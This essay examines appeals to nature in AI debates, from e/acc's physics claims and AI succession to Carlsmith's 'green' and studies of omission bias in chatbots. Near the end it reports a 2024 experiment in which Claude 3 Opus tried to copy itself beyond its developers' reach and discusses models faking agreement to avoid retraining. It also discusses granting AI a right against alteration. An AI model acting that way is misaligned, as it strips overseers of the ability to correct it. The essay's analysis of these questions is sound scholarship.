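Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) tries to base this aim on physics. ("Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon.) It starts from a theory that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. Living things do this well, and multiplying lets them do it faster. Intelligence helps them find more resources, and markets do the same for whole societies. The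 paper concludes that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and says e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe".

The physics doesn't support this much. The theory draws on a result about small systems in contact with surroundings at a temperature *T*. If a process releases heat *Q*, then

(probability of the process) / (probability of the same process in reverse) = *e*^(*Q*/*kT*),

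where *k* is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A process that releases 5*kT* of heat is *e*⁵, or about 148, times as likely to happen as to run backwards. So processes that release a lot of heat are hard to undo. But the formula compares a process only with its own reverse. To say which of two different futures is likelier, physicists also need to know how easily the system can reach each one. Nor does the formula imply that a favoured process will be quick. At ordinary pressure, thermodynamics favours the conversion of diamond into graphite, but nobody's engagement ring is in danger.

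If we wanted to turn free energy into entropy as fast as possible, we could start by burning forests. Jezos and bayeslord avoid this conclusion by changing a word. They say that matter converts free energy into *entropy* when they describe the physics, but that civilisations convert it into *utility* when they describe the universe's will. Utility sounds worth having, but it is not a concept in thermodynamics.

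Appeals to the universe's will also face a version of Mill's dilemma. If the universe's will is whatever happens, regulators carry it out just as much as the engineers they regulate. If people can thwart it, we need a reason not to. A reader who commented on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil.

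*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes the same mistake with the word "imperatives". It gives "an unequivocal no" to halting the growth of computation for the sake of the biosphere, on the grounds that growth is one of the "physical imperatives of the universe". An imperative could be a law of physics, which nobody can break and so nobody needs to be told to keep, or a command, in which case we can ask who gave it and why we should obey.

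Some of the case for e/acc concerns markets. The notes cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness, and conclude that governments should let companies experiment freely. Variety helps markets adapt, but fitness means only success in spreading, so a tobacco company that gets more teenagers addicted is fitter than its rivals. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the movement's blind faith in markets as even more worrying than its faith in technology.

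Companies that build AI also tend to present it as the next stage of a long history. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses essays by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Altman, for example, describes a progression from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age". The paper argues that such stories make the decisions of particular firms and investors look like the result of a historical logic that nobody chose. That doesn't show that anyone could stop AI, but it is a good reason to be wary when a company describes its own plans as inevitable.

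A more philosophical defence is that everybody moves from "is" to "ought" somewhere. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which looks for an ethics in cosmic evolution, treats applying natural selection to society as a bad inference of this kind, and concluding that we should promote biodiversity because humans need it as a good one. It concludes that we can't avoid the fallacy, so the real issue is how to commit it. But the biodiversity argument works because we already accept that people should have what they need, and no such shared premise links the direction of cosmic evolution to what we should do.

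### Evolution against succession

People who fear AI also appeal to evolution. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect how many copies they leave. AI systems can meet all three, since developers copy and modify the ones that succeed. The paper predicts that selection will favour selfish AI agents, compares them to an invasive species, and urges us to prevent humans from becoming a "second-class species". It shares e/acc's view that competition will shape AI but does not welcome the result.

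*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* tries to persuade people who care only about how far evolution goes. It uses the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. The paper argues that AI is more likely than humanity to stagnate or die out, because humanity comes from billions of years of evolution and AI from a few decades of design. The rule is too crude for this, since it would also favor bacteria over people.

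A simpler reply is that we may care about our own future without proving that it has cosmic importance. *Alignment and succession* includes the argument that you are allowed to have goals "just because you have them", and that you and your descendants may go on living. Cohen's conservatism supports this reply more than it supports most objections to enhancement, because succession threatens particular people and their ways of life. A better replacement would not make up for losing them, just as Job's second family did not make up for the loss of his first. The reply is weaker if succession happens slowly and by consent, with some people choosing AI heirs as others now choose not to have children.

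### Created order

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, teaches that creation has an "intrinsic order" that reflects God's plan. It counts technology as part of that plan because God gave people their skills and they use them to help perfect the world. On this view, AI is not wrong for being artificial.

The Vatican's main complaint is that people misunderstand what AI is. In its view, human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, looks for truth and loves other people, while AI performs tasks. Its note therefore calls AI a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. If we forget the difference, we may start to value people for the work they can do. The Vatican answers that human dignity doesn't depend on ability, so an unconscious person has it as fully as anyone else. This is a good reply to the argument that AI should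 succeed humans, and non-Catholics can use it too. If greater intelligence doesn't give some people the right to rule others, it isn't obvious why it would give machines that right.

On this view, worshipping AI would breach the created order. Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) quotes the note's warning that people must never give AI "undue worth". The note supports this with a biblical passage about men who worship things they have made. Teslo's acquaintance, who expects an "AI God", seems to be the sort of person the Vatican has in mind.

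The Vatican would also have doubts about Vera and Theodore. It approves of AI that helps people connect with one another, but thinks that someone who puts AI in the place of other people risks exchanging real relationships for a "lifeless image". It argues that no AI can feel empathy, because emotions involve a whole person and especially a body. That claim about AI could turn out to be false, perhaps for a future system with its own body. The Vatican would then have to change its objection to Theodore, even though he would still be artificial.

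Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter to the whole Church, calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance and criticises movements that hope to take us beyond the human. Here the Church comes closer to a plain appeal to nature. The European Conservative's *Magnifica Humanitas* quotes the pope's call to accept human limitations as "a natural and positive reality". But some limitations are neither good nor worth accepting, and *Antiqua et Nova* itself praises technology for remedying evils that used to "harm and limit" us. The Church has to rely on natural law, and its account of what human beings are for, to distinguish the limits that medicine may remove from those we should accept.

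### Harmony

Chinese traditions offer a different idea of natural order, in which the parts of a whole fit together without a creator's plan. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, tells of an old gardener who carries water to his vegetables in a pitcher. A traveller recommends a device that would take far less effort. The gardener already knows about it, but says that people who use clever machines develop scheming hearts, and that he would be ashamed to use one. Like Sandel, he is making a prediction about character. It seems a poor prediction for taps and hosepipes, but it may be a better one for students who let a chatbot do their thinking, and teachers could test it.

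Confucian writers care less about leaving things alone. An old commentary on China's early history compares harmony to a soup in which the cook balances vinegar, salt and fish. It adds that a ruler whose ministers only agree with him is like a cook who seasons water with water. An AI partner that is "always on your side", as Replika's advertising promises, seems similar to those ministers. The same objection applies to a flattering husband, so it doesn't depend on the partner being artificial. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi thought that human nature was bad and that people become good only through deliberate effort, for which he used a word that can also mean "artificial".

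In 2019 a Chinese government committee put "harmony and friendliness" first among its principles for AI. "Harmony" is vague enough to suit almost any policy, and Chinese internet users joke that censors "harmonise" the posts they delete. The classical Chinese comparison of harmony to soup offers an argument against such censorship, because a good soup combines different flavours, including strong ones.

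### Two stories about balance

Joe Carlsmith's *On green* approaches these questions through two works of fantasy. In Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, young wizards learn that the world is "in balance, in Equilibrium", that lighting a candle casts a shadow, and that they must not change even a pebble until they know what good and evil will follow. The wise Ogion once calmed an earthquake, but he lets rain fall on him when other wizards would send it away. Le Guin knew the Daoist classics well and published her own version of one.

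Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, seems to answer her in his story *The Sword of the Good* (2009). A wizard tells the hero that the Lord of Dark plans to cast a spell that will destroy the Equilibrium. The Lord of Dark replies that there is no Equilibrium. He says that some people live in castles while others starve, that plague strikes in some years, and that wizards talk of balance only when they "don't want to bother" to help. The hero comes to agree, kills the wizard and lets the Lord of Dark cast his spell, which will give him power over reality.

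In his speech, the Lord of Dark makes Mill's argument against treating nature as a guide, and it works equally well against anyone who calls poverty or plague a natural balance. Le Guin's rule is also too strict, since nobody knows everything that will follow from moving a pebble or leaving it where it is. But her wizards do use magic when it is needed.

Carlsmith sympathizes with the Lord of Dark's complaint but is alarmed by the ending. He reads the spell as a metaphor for building advanced AI. The hero checks that the Lord of Dark means well, then gives him unlimited, unaccountable power. In 1996 the young Yudkowsky reasoned in much the same way. Disgusted by disease, hunger and death, he made his temporary definition of good reaching the "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, "as fast as possible". He has since disowned that writing and now wants the opposite policy.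 Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky's later fear of an AI that sweeps away what was there before and remakes everything is itself conservative.

### What Carlsmith finds in "green"

Carlsmith calls Le Guin's attitude "green", after the colours in the card game Magic: The Gathering. Roughly, white stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion, while green stands for nature, tradition and letting things be. He considers how each of three other colours would explain it:

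- To blue, it is caution. The world is complicated, we know too little to remake it, and old arrangements often have reasons that we can't see.
- To white, it is a set of moral rules against trampling on other creatures.
- To black, it is the acceptance of weakness. There is no point in struggling against what we can't change.

All of these are sensible, but caution about our ignorance and acceptance of our weakness may matter less if AI gives people much more knowledge and power. Carlsmith thinks that people with that much power would need green more, so he looks for what the other colours leave out. He names respect, joy in what we do not control, and attunement, which is more than knowledge and which he discusses in another essay.

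Carlsmith explains respect with the example of someone casually cutting down a giant, ancient redwood for lumber. He thinks there is something wrong with this, though he doesn't think the tree is conscious or has rights, and he isn't worrying about lost medicines. He also imagines meeting an emissary from an alien civilisation billions of years old. He thinks we should fear its power and consider its moral claims on us, but also listen to it with humility, as a sensible child listens to an adult without obeying blindly.

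The point about joy is easier to defend. People who love, dance, surf or listen to music enjoy encountering something they do not fully control. Carlsmith worries that we could lose this even if AI never harms anyone, and asks what love is "if you can design your lover". That question applies to Vera because Theodore is a customised chatbot. It would apply equally to a human partner she could adjust at will, but not to an artificial one with a stubborn mind of his own.

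An accelerationist might say that the same joy should lead us to let AI systems develop their own values. Carlsmith answers that nothing can choose its own values from scratch, so either we or some other process will shape what AI systems care about. He sees no freedom in leaving that to a random number generator. Kahane makes a similar point about leaving children's genes to chance.

Carlsmith thinks green makes people too passive and too modest about the future. He thinks we should aim for something far better than Le Guin's utopia, a stable society with a modest standard of living. He suspects that his feeling about the redwood might not survive reflection, since it seems to depend on the tree's size, age and charm. Respect of this kind can also lead to status quo bias, and showing it to a dangerous alien could get us killed.

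His deepest doubt is whether nature can be a guide at all. Some natural behavior is a poor model, such as that of ants that raid other species' nests and raise the captured young as workers. A worse problem is that whatever anyone does becomes part of nature. We could take a redwood's long survival as evidence that it should stand, but by the same reasoning, someone cutting it down would seem to be evidence that it should fall. The last two northern white rhinos, both female, are alive because people guard them, and it is hard to say whether guarding them respects nature or resists it.

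Carlsmith offers one defence of green. People who think that nature is all there is, and who refuse to take moral guidance from it, still trust their own deepest values, which nature also produced. So everybody trusts some part of nature, and green is just a matter of trusting more of it. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the is–ought gap as decisive. But a value's origin doesn't tell us whether to keep it. Evolution produced cruelty as well as kindness, and we don't have to value either for that reason.

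### The reversal test and AI

The reversal test works on small changes in a quantity, such as the pace of AI development. Someone who opposes both speeding it up a little and slowing it down a little should explain why the present pace is best. It would be surprising if it were, since the pace results from investment, chip supply and competition between firms, and nobody set it with the public good in mind. People who want AI development to go slower or faster pass the test easily, but accelerationists should also say how fast would be too fast. Hardly anyone who wants to slow down is asking to keep civilisation in the "static equilibrium" that Jezos and bayeslord warn against.

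The test is much less conclusive about superintelligence. People can reject a very large change without thinking that the present is ideal, and this change might also be permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 30 per cent chance of doing 200 units of harm. With ten more years of research, we would lose 5 units through delayed benefits but learn which outcome to expect, so we would build it only if it was safe. The table compares the average results, first if the decision is final and then if we could reverse a bad outcome with a total loss of 10 units.

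| | Build now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 | 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65 |
| Reversible | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67 | 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65 |

Building AI now and finding out what happens is slightly better than waiting if we can undo a mistake, but waiting is much better if we can't, even though building now would probably turn out well. This argument for waiting isn't status quo bias, and it doesn't rely on the idea that AI is unnatural. It does assume that ten years of research would teach us something important, which an accelerationist can reasonably challenge.

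### The evolutionary challenge and AI

Bostrom and Sandberg ask of any proposed human enhancement why we have not already evolved to have it. Evolution could not have made a data centre, so the absence of data centres from nature is no sign of a hidden drawback. The question does apply to the augmented humans Sutton mentions. If a brain implant would sharpen our attention all day, we should ask what disadvantages this would have had for our ancestors and whether those disadvantages remain.

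Evolution may also help us understand people who use AI without changing their bodies. We evolved to like sweet food when it was scarce, and that liking harms us now that sweet food is plentiful. Our desire for approval may be similar. Our ancestors had to earn approval from people who could withhold it, while a chatbot can supply it without limit. This is only a hypothesis, and it would count against a chatbot designed to flatter but not against one that told users when they were wrong.

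The comparison with invasive species fits AI better than it fits gene therapy, because AI agents can copy themselves and spread among people who have no experience of them. Most species introduced to a new place die out or do little harm, but a few do enormous damage, and it is hard to tell in advance which. In the 1880s New Zealanders released stoats to control rabbits. The stoats also ate kiwi chicks, and conservationists are still trying to get rid of them. That history is a reason to test new AI agents where people can still shut them down.

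## Whether AI systems should be given such intuitions

A woman deciding whether to have the intelligence therapy may well ask a chatbot for advice. If the chatbot reproduced the common suspicion of unnatural things, it would pass that suspicion on to her and to everyone else who asked, perhaps without its developers intending it.

### How a preference for the natural could get in

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, and a preference for the natural, or for keeping things as they are, could enter at any stage. In the first, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, explain that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of wording in that text. If people mostly use "unnatural" as a criticism, the model probably will too.

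Next, people pick the better answer from each pair, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers of that kind. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, points out that these raters are not usually experts in ethics and may reward an answer for sounding confident. They may also reward one for sounding cautious.

Finally, developers can write down principles and train the model to criticise and revise its answers using those principles. A preference for the natural added at this stage would be a deliberate choice.

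### Reading values off behaviour

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, criticise the idea that AI can learn morality by imitating people. For example, we could program a machine to be honest, or to be only as honest as the average person. The second policy has an is–ought gap, because it bases how the machine ought to behave on how people do behave. Imitation can also be dangerous in practice. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and Microsoft shut it down after users sent it racist and misogynistic messages and it replied in kind.

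Kim and colleagues argue that it is self-defeating to assume machines ought to have the values we observe in people, because people don't want all the values they observe in one another. Most people cheat a little, for example, but hardly anyone wants machines to learn that. The same problem arises with naturalness. A developer can learn from surveys that people find romance with a robot unnatural, but still needs a reason to think that a chatbot should discourage it.

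Designers need moral judgment to choose good examples for a machine to imitate. A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but it might have learned to jostle people if its designers had trained it on a crowded New York street. Designers who choose polite pedestrians have decided that politeness is good. The Moral Machine is a website that has collected more than 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save. Its designers kept racial prejudice out of the data by not asking about race, which was itself a moral judgment.

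*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that letting machines evolve their own norms in a simulation would not help, since a norm isn't right just because it evolved. The paper also questions whether developers should train AI on the intuitions of professional ethicists. We could check that those intuitions were reliable only by identifying the right principles in some other way, and then we could use those principles directly.

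They propose instead to give AI principles that do not come from observation, and to use observation only to establish the facts. One of these principles is that your reasons for an act must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. Suppose a man steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install better security and he would not get away with it, so the theft is wrong.

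A woman who wants the intelligence therapy to understand more mathematics passes this test, because the therapy would still help her if everyone had it, but a woman who only wants to be cleverer than her colleagues fails. An AI system could distinguish the two without any idea of what is natural. However, the verdict depends on how each woman describes her reasons, and philosophers who judge acts only by their results would reject the principle.

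AI companies have since answered part of the objection. Raters say which answers they think are better, and people can disapprove of things they do themselves, so ratings are a better guide than behaviour. Some companies also publish their principles, so others can see and dispute the moral premises. But a rating still shows only what a rater thinks, and rating can introduce a bias that was not in the original text.

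### Tests for a preference for doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. They gave four language models and 285 Americans the same 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, along with nine problems about cooperation. The models favoured doing nothing more often than the human participants did, even when acting would have helped more people. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The human participants did not show this bias. Both biases reappeared when the researchers reworded the dilemmas and when they used everyday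 problems from a Reddit forum.

The last experiment compared three versions of one model, Llama 3.1, to find the cause. The version trained only to predict text showed neither bias, nor did a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. The version trained as a chatbot showed both. Maier concluded that efforts to make the model behave well had produced the biases. Raters could easily have preferred the more cautious answer each time without seeing the pattern their choices created. But this experiment covered only one family of models, and other biases may have other sources. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), which tested ChatGPT and Qwen, treats their decision biases as imitation of people.

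Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more models on more dilemmas in *OMIT the Action*. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that favors killing the deer will answer yes to telling the friend to do it and no to objecting. A model that answers no both times prefers inaction, whatever happens to the deer.

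Lee and colleagues prepared 657 such pairs. They had a language model answer each one in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of the five consistently took opposite sides. They then tested eight other models without assigning them roles. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose inaction twice, action twice, or the same outcome twice. The numbers after some models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

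| Model | Inaction twice | Action twice | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A model that answered at random would choose inaction both times in a quarter of the pairs and action both times in another quarter, so a large difference between those two columns indicates bias. Seven of the models lean towards inaction and Gemini 2.0 Flash leans towards action. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model chose inaction both times less often than the smaller one. None of these eight is among the most capable models of late 2026, but Lee and colleagues also tested five frontier models, and the 218 selected pairs again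 produced more omission bias than randomly selected ones. The 218 pairs are unusually hard. The eight models chose inaction both times on an average of 30 per cent of them, compared with only about 12 per cent of the pairs left out.

There are two problems with treating these results as evidence of a preference for the existing or the natural. First, "no" always means inaction in this test, so a model that tended to say no would get the same score as one that preferred inaction. Second, doing nothing is different from keeping things as they are, the distinction that Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test relies on. A model that always chose to keep the deer alive would refuse to give the word and then stop the friend, and it would be scored as unbiased.

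Neither study set out to compare natural options with artificial ones. Researchers could adapt the experiments on food and medicine by asking models to choose between a natural drug and a chemically identical artificial one. They would need to word the question in many ways, because Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers.

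Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce omission bias by changing the instructions. In one version, the model answered, imagined the same situation with the default reversed, and then answered again. This resembles the reversal test, but on average it made the bias worse. Having the model state a general moral principle before answering worked better. The researchers suggest that an uncertain model tends to choose inaction first and then find reasons for it. If people do the same, the reversal test may work best on someone who has not yet taken a side.

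The better instructions also made the models choose action twice more often, so part of the apparent improvement was a shift to the opposite bias. The title of Dentella and colleagues' paper applies here, because a model with less of one bias doesn't necessarily make better decisions.

### Effects on users

When Dolan's article appeared, Maier said that nobody knew whether biased advice from chatbots swayed people. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest that it can. They built two chatbots, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they judged them again after discussing each with one of the chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone once more. People moved towards the view of the chatbot they had talked to. Just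 after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they relied on rules, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.53.

In the second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas, some with a chatbot and some without. They then rated 11 new policies that the chatbots had not discussed, imagining that their local government was considering them. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot made people rely more on moral rules, and that this made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. These included abortion rights, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination and the death penalty, which seldom have the same supporters, so the effect looks more like reluctance to change than a political slant. Lyu and colleagues connect it with omission bias and status quo bias. The other chatbot had no consistent effect on people's views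 of the policies.

These estimates depend on a statistical model of how the chatbot's influence worked, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison between groups. The policies were also all new, and many of them involve force or killing, so people may have objected to the policies themselves rather than to change. Researchers could check by asking some participants whether to repeal the same policies, since people who dislike change would oppose repeal as well.

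Chatbots can influence people without arguing. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries tended to be more positive. A chatbot with a slight bias against unfamiliar medical treatments could presumably influence patients in the same way.

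### What the companies write down

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By that description, a chatbot should help the woman think about the therapy without steering her towards or away from it.

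None of the five values mentions nature, and OpenAI's caution comes from other concerns. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) recommended controlling side effects to limit the damage from a model's errors, which is sensible whether a model is working on a forest or a spreadsheet. The closest thing to a preference for custom is that models should follow relevant social and professional norms. The word "relevant" matters because social norms once condemned interracial marriage. If OpenAI treated a norm's existence as enough reason to follow it, it would be making the mistake that Kim and colleagues describe.

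Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in hard cases. Advice about enhancement is a hard case, because people disagree about the values involved. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* does say that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue on their own, because the company values human autonomy. So a model should not act on its own view of whether enhancement would be good for the species.

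Anthropic comes closer to an appeal to nature in its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the values it hopes Claude will have. Anthropic asks Claude to be humble about how much it understands and to take care with what it inherits, including the natural world. The document compares Claude to a newcomer with unusual power to create and destroy.

The advice that Claude respect what it inherits is mostly about caution. It covers the natural world, but it also applies to a hospital's records or a country's laws. A newcomer should be careful because it may not understand what it is changing and may be unable to restore it. Both reasons weaken as the newcomer learns more and as its actions become easier to undo. But such respect could also mean something like Cohen's conservatism, which would protect valuable things, natural or artificial, even from an AI that made no mistakes.

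### Whether an AI would keep the values we gave it

Sekatskaya doubts that principles will last if companies impose them. She argues that a sufficiently capable model will treat them as outside constraints and pretend to agree with them to avoid retraining. She cites a 2024 experiment with an older model, Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, it tried to copy itself out of its developers' reach in 35 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 per cent in scenarios that did not mention retraining.

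She hopes that what she calls natural alignment will work better. People's moral sense evolved because it helped them cooperate, and AI systems can pick up a version of it from human writing, ratings and written principles. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because they live in similar conditions. Likewise, AI systems that need to cooperate may arrive at some of our norms, such as not killing members of one's own group. This partly answers Kim and colleagues' objection to evolved norms, because she argues that some norms are useful to any agents who depend on one another, not that a norm is right just because it evolved.

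A superintelligent AI might not depend on us, though, and could delete its moral sense. Sekatskaya answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people from caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward. An AI that really cared about humanity would likewise refuse to delete that concern. She thinks this would require the AI to be a genuine agent that identifies with its values, and us to give it legal rights, including protection from alteration without its consent.

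The thought experiment applies equally to bad values. An AI that identified with a prejudice against outsiders, which may also have evolved, would refuse a pill that removed the prejudice. Her case for cooperation gives us no reason to pass on every human intuition. An AI that inherited our suspicion of artificial things, for example, would have to be suspicious of itself. If we also gave it a right not to be altered, we could not correct these mistakes without its agreement. This is a good reason to find out which biases a model has before granting it such a right.

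### For and against building in caution

The best reason to make AI systems cautious is that some mistakes are permanent, which is also a reason to wait before building a superintelligence. If an AI agent asks before deleting a company's old files, somebody loses only a few minutes. This reason applies mainly to what an AI system does on its own initiative, because a person can usually do the same thing later if the system holds back.

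The difficulty of undoing an action is a much weaker reason for a chatbot to advise people against acting than for an AI system to avoid acting itself. Doing nothing can be irreversible too, since a child who dies of measles cannot be vaccinated later. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that uncertainty about a vaccine's risks made people more reluctant to vaccinate. A chatbot that considered which mistake would be harder to undo would often recommend the vaccine, while one that simply preferred inaction or natural immunity would not.

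Chatbots also advise many people at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 doctors are judging a new treatment that works, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting it. If they decide separately, about 100 will reject it, and the patients of the other 900 will show that it works. If they all follow one chatbot with the same 10 per cent chance of error, the average number of mistakes is still 100, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 doctors will reject the treatment.

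If many doctors rely on the same chatbot, they might all accept a harmful treatment or all reject a good one. The first risk could justify making the chatbot cautious. But patients who take a harmful treatment get sick, and somebody will probably notice. If everyone rejects a good treatment, there are no patients whose recovery could reveal the mistake, so a widely used chatbot with a bias towards inaction could be wrong for a long time before anyone found out. Harm that people notice may still be permanent, though, so the chatbot should be more cautious about treatments whose effects doctors can't reverse.

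Many people disagree about the values at stake in enhancement, and a chatbot that discourages embryo screening takes a side in the dispute, as does one that promotes it. A defender of caution could say that this disagreement is a reason for a chatbot to favor leaving things as they are, but explaining what people on each side believe and letting the user decide would be more neutral.

Even a developer who thinks human suspicion of the unnatural contains some wisdom has little reason to copy it into a chatbot. Unlike an experienced nurse's hunch, a suspicion that a chatbot learned from human writing has no separate experience behind it. If a woman asking the chatbot about a therapy already shares the suspicion, she should not count the chatbot's as a second warning.

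A chatbot could better help a woman considering a therapy by telling her how many people have had it, how long doctors have followed them, and which of its effects are reversible. If she said it still felt unnatural, the chatbot could ask what she was afraid might happen.
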